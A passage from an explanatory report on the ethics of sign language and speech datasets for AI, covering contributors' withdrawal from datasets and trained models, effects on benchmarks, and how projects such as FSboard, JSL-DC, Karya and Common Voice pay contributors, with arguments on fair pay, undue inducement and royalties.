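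Regulators and courts don't always accept that broad consent is specific enough. *Dynamic Consent* describes how the Swedish data protection authority temporarily suspended LifeGene, a biobank that had already recruited many people, because the authority considered the description of the research too vague.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the European Union and amended it in 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act explicitly allows consent to an area of research and makes clear that commercial research can count as scientific. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would also allow scientific research to have a commercial aim. The package would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, as long as people have an unconditional right to object. That right could help contributors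 more than the right to withdraw consent, because a company that downloads a public dataset usually never had their consent.

### The server, the next version and the copies

If one of the 15 people in JSL-DC's training set signs the withdrawal form, the team removes her videos from its servers. That would be about 2,000 videos if the training signers contributed equally. People outside the project may still have copies, because the dataset has already been released publicly.

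The team can then publish a new version without her, but anyone who has both versions can compare them and find out which person withdrew. A team can make this less obvious by removing several people at once or by combining removals with other changes.

Common Voice publishes new versions regularly, and each one is a convenient opportunity to remove people who have withdrawn. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)*, based on information from the project itself, states that volunteers can delete their accounts at any time and that this removes their username and email address. Removing their recordings is a separate matter. Volunteers who want their recordings taken out should probably ask before they delete their account, since the email address links them to their contributions. People who recorded without an account may find it hard to show which clips are theirs.

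The copies are a bigger problem. The JSL-DC team can't make others delete them, and the licence on those copies remains valid. Mozilla tries to discourage people from hosting copies of Common Voice elsewhere, but its list of downloaders covers only people who got the files directly from Mozilla. Barn notes that even UK Biobank, which approves its users, can't remove data from finished studies or from datasets that researchers already hold.

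The GDPR helps a little here. An organisation that made data public and now has to delete it must take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the request. Later users in the European Union also have their own duties. If the JSL-DC signer knew that a German university had downloaded her videos, she could write to it and object, even though she lives in Japan.

Crasborn suggests that even if a consent form legally entitles researchers to keep a video online, removing it could be worthwhile for the sake of their relationship with the signer and the deaf community.

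### What removal from a trained model can achieve

The European Union of the Deaf's *Model Agreement for the Ethical Use of Sign Language Data in AI* is a template contract for deaf signers. Under clause 5, withdrawal stops future use but may not remove data from published or trained systems. Clause 12 has a similar exception for when withdrawal is "no longer technically possible", and gives data in published models as an example.

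"Technically possible" is a generous standard for the contractor. A company can nearly always retrain a model without one person's videos, but the cost varies. Retraining a small recognition model on JSL-DC without one of its 15 people is well within an ordinary research budget. Retraining a speech model built on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio could be very expensive, and one person's voice would have made almost no difference to it. A better contract would set a deadline for retraining, or at least state that the next training run counts as a future use, so that a signer who withdrew would be left out of later models even if the current one stayed in service.

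Developers can prepare for withdrawals by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate smaller model on each, and combining the models' answers. When someone withdraws, the developer only has to retrain the model that used their recordings. This requires keeping all of a person's clips in the same part. Each model also learns from fewer people, which usually makes it less accurate.

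Another method, approximate unlearning, adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the clips. It takes much less computation than retraining, but the result is hard to check. A tester can compare how the model handles the withdrawn clips and similar clips that were not in its training data, but passing that test doesn't prove that the withdrawn clips have no remaining influence. Researchers have adjusted language models in this way and then recovered much of the supposedly removed material with a little extra training. Anyone who promises a contributor complete removal without retraining therefore can't show that they have achieved it.

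The effect of removal also depends on the model. A model that only identifies signs doesn't reproduce Ines's appearance, so removing her videos from its training data mainly respects her decision. Removal matters more for a model that generates signing or speech, because it could reproduce a contributor's appearance or voice. But many voice-cloning systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio even if the speaker wasn't in the training data, so deleting Ines's recordings wouldn't stop them from copying hers. The developer would have to block her voice specifically. Some researchers have done this by training models to produce a different voice when asked for a particular person's.

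Regulators can go further than the template does. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built with users' photos, after finding that the company had misled them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts that these regulators may order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully. These powers do much less for someone who consented freely and later changed her mind, because the training was lawful when it happened.

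### When someone leaves a test set

A withdrawal from the test set affects everyone who uses the benchmark. JSL-DC's two test signers together account for 10.3 percent of its videos, or about 3,800. If one of them withdrew, the test set would lose about half its videos, and nobody could properly rerun the test behind the published scores.

Suppose a test set has the same number of videos from each of two signers, and a model recognises 96 percent of one signer's signs and 88 percent of the other's. Its score is 92 percent. If the second signer withdraws, the score rises to 96 percent although the model hasn't changed. A new model that scores 95 percent on the remaining signer would look better than the old published result, but it would be worse than the old model on the same videos.

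The team could run the older models again on the smaller test set, if the models' developers had published them. It could also recruit another signer and start a new series of scores. In either case, researchers have to say which version they used. Some will probably keep using the old one to make comparison easier, which would keep the signer's videos in use after she had asked the team to remove them.

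Test sets with more people make this less of a problem. Sem-Lex has 10 test signers and FSboard has 15, so one person is about a tenth of the first group and a fifteenth of the second. If losing one or two people would ruin the benchmark, the team has a strong reason to hope that nobody withdraws. A collector who wants the right to withdraw to work in practice should therefore put enough people in the test set to keep the benchmark usable after such a loss.

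## What contributors are paid

Contributors lose much of their control over a recording once it is public, so their initial payment may be all they ever get from it. Most projects pay a piece rate, a fixed amount per recorded item. Comparing a piece rate with a wage requires knowing how long each item takes, which few teams publish. The minimum wages below are only for comparison, because people who record themselves for research usually aren't employees and minimum-wage law doesn't normally cover them.

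### Sign language projects

Georg and colleagues paid FSboard signers about $300 for 1,000 fingerspelled phrases, or 30 cents a phrase, and report that the work typically took 8 to 12 hours. That is about $25 to $37.50 an hour. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009, so even a signer who took 12 hours earned more than three times the minimum.

The signers worked much longer than the finished video lasts. The published clips average about 6 seconds, but 8 to 12 hours for 1,000 phrases works out at 29 to 43 seconds a phrase. Signers presumably spent the rest of the time reading the phrase, pressing buttons and starting again after mistakes. Dividing their pay by the hours of footage would give about $170 an hour, roughly five to seven times what they earned per hour of work.

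FSboard's signers received at least $44,100 in total, based on $300 for each of the 147 people. Some were paid twice, once for the stock phrases and once for the addresses, names and phone numbers, so the real total is higher. At 30 cents each, the 151,000 published phrases come to $45,300. Including the phrases the team discarded when it divided the dataset could bring the total to about $64,000. These sums leave out the phones and whatever Google paid the Deaf Professional Arts Network for recruiting.

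JSL-DC has the highest hourly rate of the sign language projects. Takaki and colleagues offered 75,000 yen for 5,400 signs, or about 14 yen a sign. The work took 8.7 hours on average, or 5.8 seconds a sign, so contributors earned about 8,600 yen an hour. That is about seven times Tokyo's minimum wage, which is the highest in Japan and rose to 1,226 yen in October 2025. At 150 yen to the dollar, roughly the average exchange rate for 2025, the full payment is $500, or $57 an hour.

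It's unclear whether the 8.7 hours include the introductory meeting or the breaks between the app's 180 short sessions. Even if these doubled the time, the rate would be about 4,300 yen an hour, more than three times Tokyo's minimum wage.

The other two projects are harder to judge. ASL Citizen contributors received a $30 gift card for every 300 videos, or 10 cents a video, for up to 3,000 signs, so nobody could earn much more than $300. Kezar and colleagues paid Sem-Lex contributors $15 for training, $20 per 100 trials and a $100 bonus for every 1,000 trials. In each trial, the contributor saw one sign and answered with up to three others. Contributors earned $300 for 1,000 trials, or 30 cents a trial, compared with 20 cents a trial without the bonus. If every trial produced three signs, they earned 10 cents a sign with the bonus and 6.7 cents without it.

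Neither team reports how long the work took. The table shows how much the hourly figure depends on that.

| Time per sign | Signs per hour | Hourly pay at 10 cents a sign | Hourly pay at 6.7 cents a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | $36 | $24 |
| 20 seconds | 180 | $18 | $12 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | $12 | $8 |

At 10 cents a sign, the 5.8 seconds a sign from JSL-DC would give $62 an hour, but that pace is probably too fast for the American projects. JSL-DC contributors kept repeating the same signs, so they soon knew what was coming. ASL Citizen contributors watched a new sign each time and could re-record their own version, and Sem-Lex contributors had to think of an answer before filming.

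At 10 cents a sign, a contributor who needs 50 seconds for each sign earns less than the federal minimum wage. Many states set a higher minimum. Massachusetts, where Boston University helped run both projects, raised its minimum to $15 an hour in 2023, and a contributor would have had to finish each sign within 24 seconds to earn that much. Probably only some people could work that fast.

Desai and colleagues describe the fluent signer who filmed the model videos for ASL Citizen as a paid member of the research team but do not give a rate, which would have been a useful comparison.

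### Speech projects

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs the Speech Accessibility Project, which records people whose disabilities affect their speech so that voice recognition will work better for them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund it. According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, participants receive $180 for 600 samples, or 30 cents a sample. The project's *Voice recognition project recruiting adults with cerebral palsy* (January 2024) lists the same rate.

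The project doesn't say how many hours the work takes, because some people finish in a few days and others take a week or more. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment page for people who have had a stroke, estimates about 7 hours, or about $26 an hour. A participant who speaks slowly or tires easily and needs 14 hours earns $13 an hour. Piece rates therefore pay the least per hour to the people whose speech is most affected, though their recordings may be the ones engineers need most. The project also pays up to $90 to a caregiver who helps with the recording.

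About 2,000 people had submitted recordings by the end of September 2025, according to the Speech Accessibility Project. If all of them finished, they received about $360,000 in total, not counting payments to caregivers.

Karya, an Indian organisation that began as a Microsoft research project, pays about $5 an hour, according to Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools*, which describes a worker who earned 2,000 rupees for about five hours of work over 11 days. TIME reports that a worker who read sentences aloud in Kannada, a language of southern India, received the money in their bank account within hours and a 50 percent bonus once reviewers had accepted the clips. The bonus would raise the hourly rate to about $7.50. Karya also pays royalties if a client resells the data.

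TIME puts Karya's rate at nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, which is right if the minimum is the national floor of 178 rupees a day, or about 22 rupees an hour. But Indian states set their own minimums, and Delhi's for unskilled workers was about 710 rupees a day in 2025, or about 89 rupees an hour. The 455 rupees an hour reported in NDTV's *Why Manu Chopra's AI Startup Karya Pays Rs 450 An Hour* is about five times Delhi's minimum.

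Contributors can be paid a high hourly rate and still earn little overall, because the work is occasional. Karya reports that by July 2026 it had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid $4.42 million in wages, an average of about $22 each. Many of them may have done little or no work, and the total includes pay for tasks other than recording, such as transcription. One worker, a chemistry student, had earned $535 in two years.

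African projects often pay by the amount of audio. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 3,000 hours in five Kenyan languages. Contributors received 2,000 Kenyan shillings, which the team converts to $16, for each hour of audio that reviewers accepted. In the team's pilot, an hour of raw recording held about 350 read sentences, but an accepted hour needed 800 to 1,000. Someone reading aloud would therefore need 2.3 to 2.9 hours to earn the 2,000 shillings, which is 700 to 875 shillings an hour, or $5.40 to $6.70 at the team's exchange rate of 130 shillings to the dollar.

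Wanzare and colleagues state that all their rates were above Kenya's minimum wage, and this looks right. The minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 16,000 shillings a month in 2025, which is under 100 shillings an hour for full-time work. Readers earned 2 to 2.5 shillings a sentence, while the people who wrote or translated the sentences on the same project earned 10.

Most of the Kenyan recordings were spontaneous speech about a picture or a question, paid at the same rate per validated hour. These clips lasted about a minute, so speakers spent less of their time moving from one item to the next. But reviewers rejected 6 to 17 percent of them, compared with 1.5 to 5 percent of the read sentences.

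Payments to speakers in the Kenyan collection came to about $46,000 if all 3,005 hours earned the full rate, which is close to the total Google paid for FSboard's 266 hours of video. Google's payments went to 147 people, who received $300 or more each, while the Kenyan payments were split among 4,677 people, who received about $10 on average.

*NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nigerian speakers received $15 for 250 sentences, or 6 cents a sentence. The Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá training recordings last 14 to 16 seconds a sentence, so 250 make about an hour of audio. Speakers recorded and sent the clips through the messaging app Telegram. If handling the clips took as much time as reading the sentences, they earned about $7 an hour. Nigeria's minimum wage has been 70,000 naira a month since 2024, or about $47 at 2025 exchange rates, so $15 was nearly a third of the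 monthly minimum.

Common Voice pays its readers nothing. Paying the Kenyan rate of $16 an hour for the 38,932 hours it had in December 2025 would have cost Mozilla about $620,000. *Saar-Voice* (2026), a corpus of the German dialect spoken around Saarbrücken, reports that speakers received no compensation for sessions of around an hour and that taking part had no effect on their studies or jobs.

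CLEAR Global invites people to join a "community of volunteer contributors" for TWB Voice, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the work is unpaid. Maltais and colleagues and the Speech Accessibility Project also call their speakers volunteers, and both pay them.

Professional voice work pays far more. Twine's *Voice Talent needed for R&D Project*, an undated advertisement on a freelancing site, offers $240 for recording 40 phrases in at most two hours. That is at least $120 an hour and $6 a phrase, a hundred times the Nigerian rate per sentence. The job requires a good microphone and a quiet, treated room, which explains some of the difference. But the client promises to use the voices only for internal testing and development, while contributors to a public dataset give up much more.

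In the table, only the hourly figures for FSboard, JSL-DC and Karya come from people who ran or reported on the work. The others are estimates, listed with the assumption behind each.

| Collection | Stated pay | Pay per item | Pay per hour of work | Basis for the hourly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSboard | About $300 for 1,000 phrases | 30 cents a phrase | $25 to $37.50 | 8 to 12 hours reported |
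| JSL-DC | 75,000 yen for 5,400 signs | 14 yen (9 cents) a sign | 8,600 yen ($57) | 8.7 hours reported |
| ASL Citizen | $30 gift card for 300 videos | 10 cents a sign | $12 to $36 | 10 to 30 seconds a sign assumed |
| Sem-Lex | $20 for 100 trials, $100 bonus per 1,000 | 6.7 to 10 cents a sign | $8 to $36 | 10 to 30 seconds a sign assumed |
| Speech Accessibility Project | $180 for 600 samples | 30 cents a sample | About $26 | Recruiter's estimate of 7 hours |
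| Karya | About $5 an hour | Not stated | $5, or $7.50 with bonus | Rate reported by the hour |
| AfriVoices-KE (read sentences) | 2,000 shillings per validated hour | 2 to 2.5 shillings (about 2 cents) a sentence | $5.40 to $6.70 | Sentence counts from the pilot |
| NaijaS2ST | $15 for 250 sentences | 6 cents a sentence | About $7 | Work assumed to take twice as long as the audio |
| Common Voice | None | None | None | Unpaid |
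| Saar-Voice | None | None | None | Unpaid |

### Rejected recordings, instalments and bonuses

Projects with the same piece rate can pay very different amounts, depending on which recordings they pay for. JSL-DC paid for every sign a contributor performed. At least 15 people finished, making about 81,000 recordings, but only 36,705 videos passed review and entered the dataset. Videos were often rejected because the contributor had signed a legitimate variant of the word. Paying only for published videos would have cut contributors' total pay by more than half.

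The Kenyan project paid only for validated audio, so speakers could lose pay because of background noise or a poor phone. A dashboard showed contributors which of their clips were accepted, rejected or pending. Karya, according to TIME, pays workers the basic rate quickly, and only the bonus depends on review.

The consent form for HeardAI, an American speech study, offers up to $50 on a Visa gift card, which the team pays only after checking the recordings. Under the form, participants can't withdraw once they have submitted their recordings, so they give up that right before they know whether they will be paid.

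Projects also differ in how they pay people who stop early. JSL-DC paid pro rata, so someone who completed half the signs got half the money. The Speech Accessibility Project pays $60 after each of the 200th, 400th and 600th samples, so under its published schedule someone who stops after 399 has earned $60, or about 15 cents a sample. The project also describes the work as ten sets of about 45 sentences, which makes about 450, so people joining may want to ask how they get to 600.

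If Ines, the deaf teacher, had filmed her 500 signs on ASL Citizen's terms, she would have received one $30 gift card for the first 300. Desai and colleagues don't mention part payment for an incomplete set, so she might have earned nothing for the other 200, which would bring her rate down to 6 cents a sign.

Sem-Lex's completion bonus created a stronger incentive. A contributor who stopped after 900 trials had earned $180, and would have earned another $120 for the next 100. The bonus helps the project get a complete set of answers, but it also gives people who have become uneasy about showing their face online a financial reason to continue.

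### Gift cards and personal details

ASL Citizen, HeardAI and the Speech Accessibility Project all pay with gift cards, which are easy to email. The Speech Accessibility Project uses Amazon codes, so participants can spend their pay only at Amazon, which is one of the project's funders. In the project's *Participant Q&A residents of the Mary Campbell Center share their thoughts* (2025), two participants mention buying clothes with their gift cards. The project calls the cards a "thank-you gift" in the Q&A, but it described them as compensation for people's time in its 2024 recruitment notice.

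In the United States, payments may reduce a participant's Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled people with little money. Someone who depends on it might prefer to spread the recordings over several months. Lingraphica allows up to three months, according to its page.

Paying people also means collecting details that an unpaid project doesn't need. The Kenyan team needed phone and identity numbers to make payments, and many participants were uncomfortable providing them. Others doubted that the money would come, or expected cash right after recording. The team kept payment details separate from the audio and found that local organisers whom people already trusted helped most. For Maasai and Somali, it paid these organisers 700 shillings for each person they recruited who completed an hour of validated speech. The average Maasai contributor recorded only about 0.6 hours, so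 many must have stopped short, and Wanzare and colleagues don't say whether those people received a share.

### Pay that nobody can check

*Isharah-Selfie* (Hasanaath, Aljubran and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of Saudi Sign Language that 16 people filmed with the front cameras of their phones. On pay, it reports only that signers were compensated "in accordance with local standards". This could refer to a customary fee for research participants, an interpreter's rate or an ordinary local wage. Saudi Arabia has no general minimum wage that would give the phrase a definite meaning.

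The rest of the paper gives few clues about pay. Each signer recorded about 500 sentences, which came to about 47 minutes of finished footage. FSboard shows that the length of finished footage is a poor guide to working time, and the Isharah-Selfie signers also had to follow a reference version of each sentence and sometimes record it again. Six of the 16 signers were hearing, and the paper doesn't show whether they were paid the same as the deaf signers. If they were professional interpreters paid at professional rates, the deaf signers may have received less for the same sentences.

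*AfriSwitch* (2026), a test set for recognising speech that mixes African languages with others, reports that its transcribers earned $10 to $50 an hour, above local market rates. The pay statement doesn't cover the speakers, whose voices come from YouTube videos and podcasts.

A useful pay statement would give the amount, what it was for, whether rejected recordings counted, and how long the work took. Most teams could report the time without timesheets because their software already collects it. The FSboard and JSL-DC apps, for example, both logged when a contributor started and finished each item. A team could use such a log to publish the median time and the time of its slowest contributors, who earn the least per hour under a piece rate.

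## What would make the pay fair

Whether a contributor's hourly pay is fair depends on the standard used. The usual standards are the market rate, a living wage, compensation for risk, and a share of the money the recordings later make. Suppose the university asks Ines, the deaf teacher, for 1,500 signs instead of 500, and plans to publish the videos under CC BY 4.0. The job takes her ten hours, of which she spends eight filming, one in the consent meeting and reading instructions, and one checking clips and refilming the bad ones.

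### Which market sets the price

Ines would earn $150 at ASL Citizen's price per sign, $250 to $375 at FSboard's hourly rate, and $1,200 at the rate in Twine's advertisement for voice talent. These are all market rates of a kind, and she could also cite what interpreters and sign language teachers charge, since the university wants her fluency as well as her time.

Fluent signers are few, which should raise their pay, but pay also depends on how many companies are recruiting. Say the videos are worth $2,000 to a company, and Ines would otherwise spend the ten hours tutoring for $200. Any fee between those amounts leaves both better off than no deal. If several companies need signers, they will bid the fee up towards $2,000. If only one does, which economists call a monopsony, it can offer $220 and she still gains by accepting. Many sign languages probably have at most one large project recruiting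 at any time, so the going rate may reflect little more than how few alternatives signers have. A company that can scrape videos for free also has less reason to raise its offer.

Signers could get better pay by negotiating together. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty with binding standards for work that people get through digital platforms. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling, and its protection of collective bargaining applies even to workers who aren't employees. It binds only countries that ratify it. Someone who reads sentences on a phone for Karya, the Indian data organisation, is more likely to count as a platform worker than Ines, who films signs for one university project.

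### A living wage for every hour

A living wage is what workers need for a basic but decent standard of living, which is often more than the legal minimum. The *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022), published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, give a method for turning it into a piece rate. The guidelines cover people who label data, clean it or check a model's output, but the method works for recording too. A team runs a pilot to time each task, including instructions, training and checking. It then divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks people can finish in an hour.

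If the living wage where Ines lives is $25 an hour, her ten hours come to $250, or 16.7 cents a sign. A team that counted only the eight hours of filming would pay 13.3 cents a sign, and she would earn $20 an hour over the full ten hours. Partnership on AI also tells teams to keep tracking completion times after the pilot and to pay for rejected work, except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud.

Fairwork, a project that scores companies on how they treat workers, measures pay after subtracting workers' costs, such as equipment, software and internet access. If Ines has to buy a $40 lamp, her $250 becomes $210, and the university misses the target. Fairwork also expects companies to give workers a time estimate before they accept a task, and to pay for repeat work unless the first attempt was demonstrably incomplete or fraudulent.

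If a team sets a piece rate so that someone working at the median speed earns a living wage, the slower half of contributors earn less than that. The team could base the rate on its slower contributors' times instead, or top up their pay afterwards.

Companies have made some progress towards these standards. Partnership on AI reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has adopted the guidelines across the organisation. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen, a large supplier of AI training data, 4 points out of 10 and credited it with paying the local minimum wage, but didn't list a living wage among its achievements.

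Both standards base pay on the living wage where the worker lives, so a speaker in Nairobi would receive less than one in Boston for an equally useful hour of audio. That is reasonable if the money pays for the speaker's time, because rent and food cost less in Nairobi. It is harder to defend if part of the money is for putting the speaker's voice on the internet, since both voices are equally public.

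Some ethicists have questioned whether research participants should receive wages. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, describe a debate that began when Dickert and Grady proposed paying participants the hourly wage of unskilled labourers. Anderson and Weijer objected that people who earn wages are entitled to workers' rights, such as overtime pay and the right to organise. Grant and Sugarman add that workers also have duties, and ask whether someone who has agreed to work a set number of hours for a wage could still leave at any time, as research ethics requires.

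Projects can pay people fairly when they stop early. The JSL-DC project in Japan, for example, promised them a proportionate share of the payment. If Ines withdraws her videos a year after filming them, she should still keep her $250, because she did the work.

### Paying for lasting exposure

A living wage would pay Ines the same amount whether her videos stayed in a locked archive or went online for anyone to download. *Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem in medicine. Challenge studies deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test vaccines, and the paper proposes paying them for the risk as well as for their time, pain and inconvenience.

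They also surveyed 264 members of the British public and 36 experts on such studies. The public thought volunteers should receive about three times the minimum wage, and the experts more than twice. Only 1 percent of the public thought the risk of death or serious side effects shouldn't affect the payment, compared with 37 percent of the experts.

Copying these multiples would be a mistake because the people surveyed were thinking about infection and death. But a collector can still estimate how much to pay for a risk by multiplying the chance of harm by the money needed to make up for it. Suppose Ines would need $20,000 to make up for a humiliating deepfake that spread among people she knows. A 1 in 500 chance of this over her lifetime would add $40 to a fair fee, while a 1 in 50 chance would add $400, which is more than her wages. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance, and it may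 grow as the software improves.

Grimwade and colleagues suggest comparing payments for risk with what people earn in other risky jobs. For recordings, the closest comparison may be advertising, where voice actors often charge a session fee for the recording and a separate usage fee that depends on where and for how long the advertisement runs. A signer whose face will be public worldwide for decades has a good argument for a similar arrangement.

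The university could also pay if harm occurs. In the survey, 92 percent of the public agreed that volunteers should receive money for the risk and more for any actual harm. Someone who makes a deepfake from an open dataset is unlikely to pay, so the university would have to set money aside or buy insurance. Ines might benefit more from a promise to cover her legal costs than from an extra $40.

### Can the pay be too high?

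Ethics boards often worry that a payment is too large. The Belmont Report describes an excessive or improper reward as undue influence on consent, which ethicists also call undue inducement. In Ines's case, the boards would worry that $1,200 might make her ignore a risk she would otherwise take seriously, or agree to something she thinks is wrong for her.

Emanuel's *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) argues that charges of undue inducement are almost always mistaken, because research that meets the other ethical requirements can't carry a substantial risk of serious harm. *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer*, a later editorial by Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, argues that if an ethics board has found a study reasonable without counting the payment as a benefit, no amount of money can make it unreasonable.

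This argument is strong when a good board has reviewed the project, but a company may collect recordings without one. A board also can't know what software will be able to do with a face in 2045. And a risk that is reasonable for most signers may be too high for someone hiding from a violent former partner, who might be tempted by a large fee.

Grant and Sugarman think the ethics of a payment depend on its circumstances rather than its size. Offering someone $1,000 to fill in a psychological questionnaire would be foolish, they write, but not unethical. They worry about payments when the participant depends on the researcher, when the risks are high or the study is degrading, or when the money has to overcome a strong or principled objection. If Ines is happy to appear online, paying her $1,200 does not wrong her. If she has always refused to show her face there and the university keeps raising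 its offer until she gives in, the payment is suspect. A $250 fee could also overcome her objection if she were behind with her rent.

Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested whether high pay makes people overlook risk. They did this inside two real medical trials, one on giving up smoking and one that encouraged hospital patients to walk, and randomly assigned about 650 people in each trial to different payment offers. The table shows the percentage who agreed to take part.

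| Trial | No payment | Lower payment | Higher payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | 22 | 36 ($200) | 47 ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 45 | 48 ($100) | 43 ($300) |

The money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial but made no clear difference in the other. Higher pay did not make people in either trial less sensitive to the risks they perceived. It also had no significant effect on how well they understood the trial or how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent form. The team found no evidence that the money drew in poorer people disproportionately.

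Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, found that higher pay biased the information people chose before making a decision. He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and crickets. Most of them could first choose between a video on reasons to eat the insects and one on reasons not to. The higher offer raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81 to 89 percent.

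To find out whether this harmed the students, Ambuehl had them look at, touch and smell the insects after deciding, then state the lowest payment they would accept to eat them. Someone who had accepted $30 but now wanted $45 had made a mistake. About a fifth of decisions were mistakes at $3, and just under a tenth were at $30. A stricter analysis found that the higher offer increased both gains and losses, but its results still didn't justify allowing the low payment and forbidding the high one.

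A second experiment offered students between €20 and €80 to risk losing €100. Higher offers made them too optimistic about their chances, but did not increase their mistakes enough to justify a cap on payment. Ambuehl's results could support banning an activity that harms many people, but not allowing it while keeping the pay very low.

*Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) even found an effect in the other direction. In its experiments, people took a high payment as a sign that a study was dangerous. *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes high pay as a warning sign for volunteers.

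These findings don't transfer perfectly. Ambuehl's students found out what the insects were like within the session, and his longest delay before a loss was three months. Ines may not learn about a misuse of her videos for ten years. But the evidence gives little reason to protect contributors by paying them less. Since well-paid people tend to look for encouragement to take part, it suggests that a project should make sure everyone hears the case against taking part before they agree, rather than letting them choose what to hear.

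Paying extra for public release is a problem because it rewards the choice that exposes the contributor most. The university could separate this choice from the filming by paying Ines $250 for her ten hours whatever she decides, and giving her a few weeks after filming to accept or refuse public release and the extra fee.

### When low pay exploits

Largent and colleagues define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even with that person's consent. Whether a transaction is exploitative depends on how fairly it divides the benefits and burdens. The company that offers Ines $220 for videos worth $2,000 may be exploiting her even though she gains $20 by accepting. Largent and colleagues argue that if poorer people carry most of the burden of research, the solution is to pay them enough to compensate for it. Paying them less would leave them with the same burden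 and less money.

Not everyone accepts that more money solves the problem. *Undue Inducement and Disparate Impact* proposes that an inducement is undue if it leads to disproportionate enrolment of a legally protected group. Sign language projects recruit deaf people on purpose, so this test would need adapting. For example, a team could check whether a higher fee mainly attracted deaf people from one ethnic minority, who would then bear more of the exposure.

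The stronger objection to relying on pay is that some burdens shouldn't be imposed on people even for money. A bigger fee wouldn't excuse publishing their home addresses, for example. The collector has to reduce the risks first and then pay people for those that remain.

### Unpaid recordings as a gift

Common Voice pays its volunteers nothing, which would fail any of these standards if they were workers. Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025) sets out Mozilla's case for asking people to contribute unpaid. It describes the usual ways of making datasets as broken, because companies either scrape recordings without consent or buy them as low-wage work and resell them "for huge margins". Mozilla's alternative is a dataset that the public builds and everyone can use. A volunteer who reads in Hausa helps any teacher, student or small company building something in Hausa. If no company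 sees a profit in a language, donated recordings may be the only way to build a large dataset for it.

Generosity can make unpaid work fair. Largent and colleagues call it theft to take goods without paying when they aren't meant as gifts, so it matters whether the giver intends a gift. Someone who knows that the recordings are free to all and enjoys an hour of reading aloud has no obvious complaint. Grant and Sugarman consider unpaid participation in sound medical research admirable altruism. They also mention Richard Titmuss's argument that paying blood donors undermines altruism.

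Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, so a large technology company can train a voice assistant on them and sell it to the volunteers who made them. Ten hours of reading would be worth $250 at the living wage assumed for Ines. Some people who would happily donate that to a school might not donate it to a technology company, but Common Voice doesn't let them donate only to schools.

Mozilla comes closest to a reply in a talk published by the Open Source Initiative, where it criticises companies for taking value from creators without permission or compensation and lists fair compensation among the principles of its data platform. A community can therefore charge for its recordings on the platform or give them to Common Voice, but this doesn't help an individual who reads for Common Voice and would like large companies to pay.

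A better reply is that a company's use of the recordings takes nothing away from anyone else, and that charging companies would require rules that might keep out the small local developers Mozilla wants to help. This argument is convincing for languages that companies had ignored, but weaker for English, because large companies can afford to pay English speakers and free recordings save them the expense.

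Unpaid projects also depend on people who have time to spare. Ten unpaid hours are harder to give up for someone who could have spent them earning money for food, so the poorest speakers are likely to be missing from the dataset.

### A single fee or pay that follows use

Unlike Common Voice, the European Union of the Deaf's ethical framework sets out a principle that compensation should be "proportionate to the duration, scale, and nature of the data's use" (Principle 14, as worded in Venade). For Ines, duration is the number of years the university may use the videos, and scale could mean how many organisations have them or how many people use the resulting products. The nature of the use matters because a signing avatar that copies her could compete with her for work, while a dictionary app wouldn't.

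The European Union of the Deaf's template contract only partly follows this principle. Clause 8 has a blank for a payment per hour, session or project, and rules out any further payment unless the parties agree to it in writing. A signer who fills in the form without negotiating gets one fee however widely the company uses the recordings. The contract does require an end date, which helps because a company that wants to continue after that date has to go back to the signer and may have to pay again.

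With a three-year term and $250 for each renewal, Ines would earn $1,000 over twelve years. Under CC BY 4.0, a single $250 payment could cover a licence that might last about 120 years, or roughly $2 a year.

Pay based on use can be worth far more than an hourly rate. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports on Victoria Lynn Carroll, an American voice actor who spent about a day recording for each of two AI copies of her voice. She earns a commission whenever someone's AI app answers a question in one of those voices, and together they bring in more than $4,500 a month. If that lasted a year, she would make about $54,000 from two days of recording, compared with $2,400 for twenty hours at Twine's rate.

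Few contributors could expect this. Carroll has worked full time in voiceover and acting for ten years, and Royle warns that ordinary people should expect to earn much less. The income also replaces work that Carroll has lost in recent years. She blames AI for the loss and knows that each new copy improves the technology that threatens her livelihood.

A single fee has advantages too. Ines would get the money straight away, even if nobody ever built a successful product from her videos, and she wouldn't have to trust a company's figures, as she would if her pay followed use. For most contributors, a decent fee is probably worth more than a percentage of income that may never come. A clone is different because it makes money from one recognisable person. A sensible contract would pay a fee for the recordings and require a separate agreement, with a commission, for cloning.

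### Why royalties don't fit an open licence

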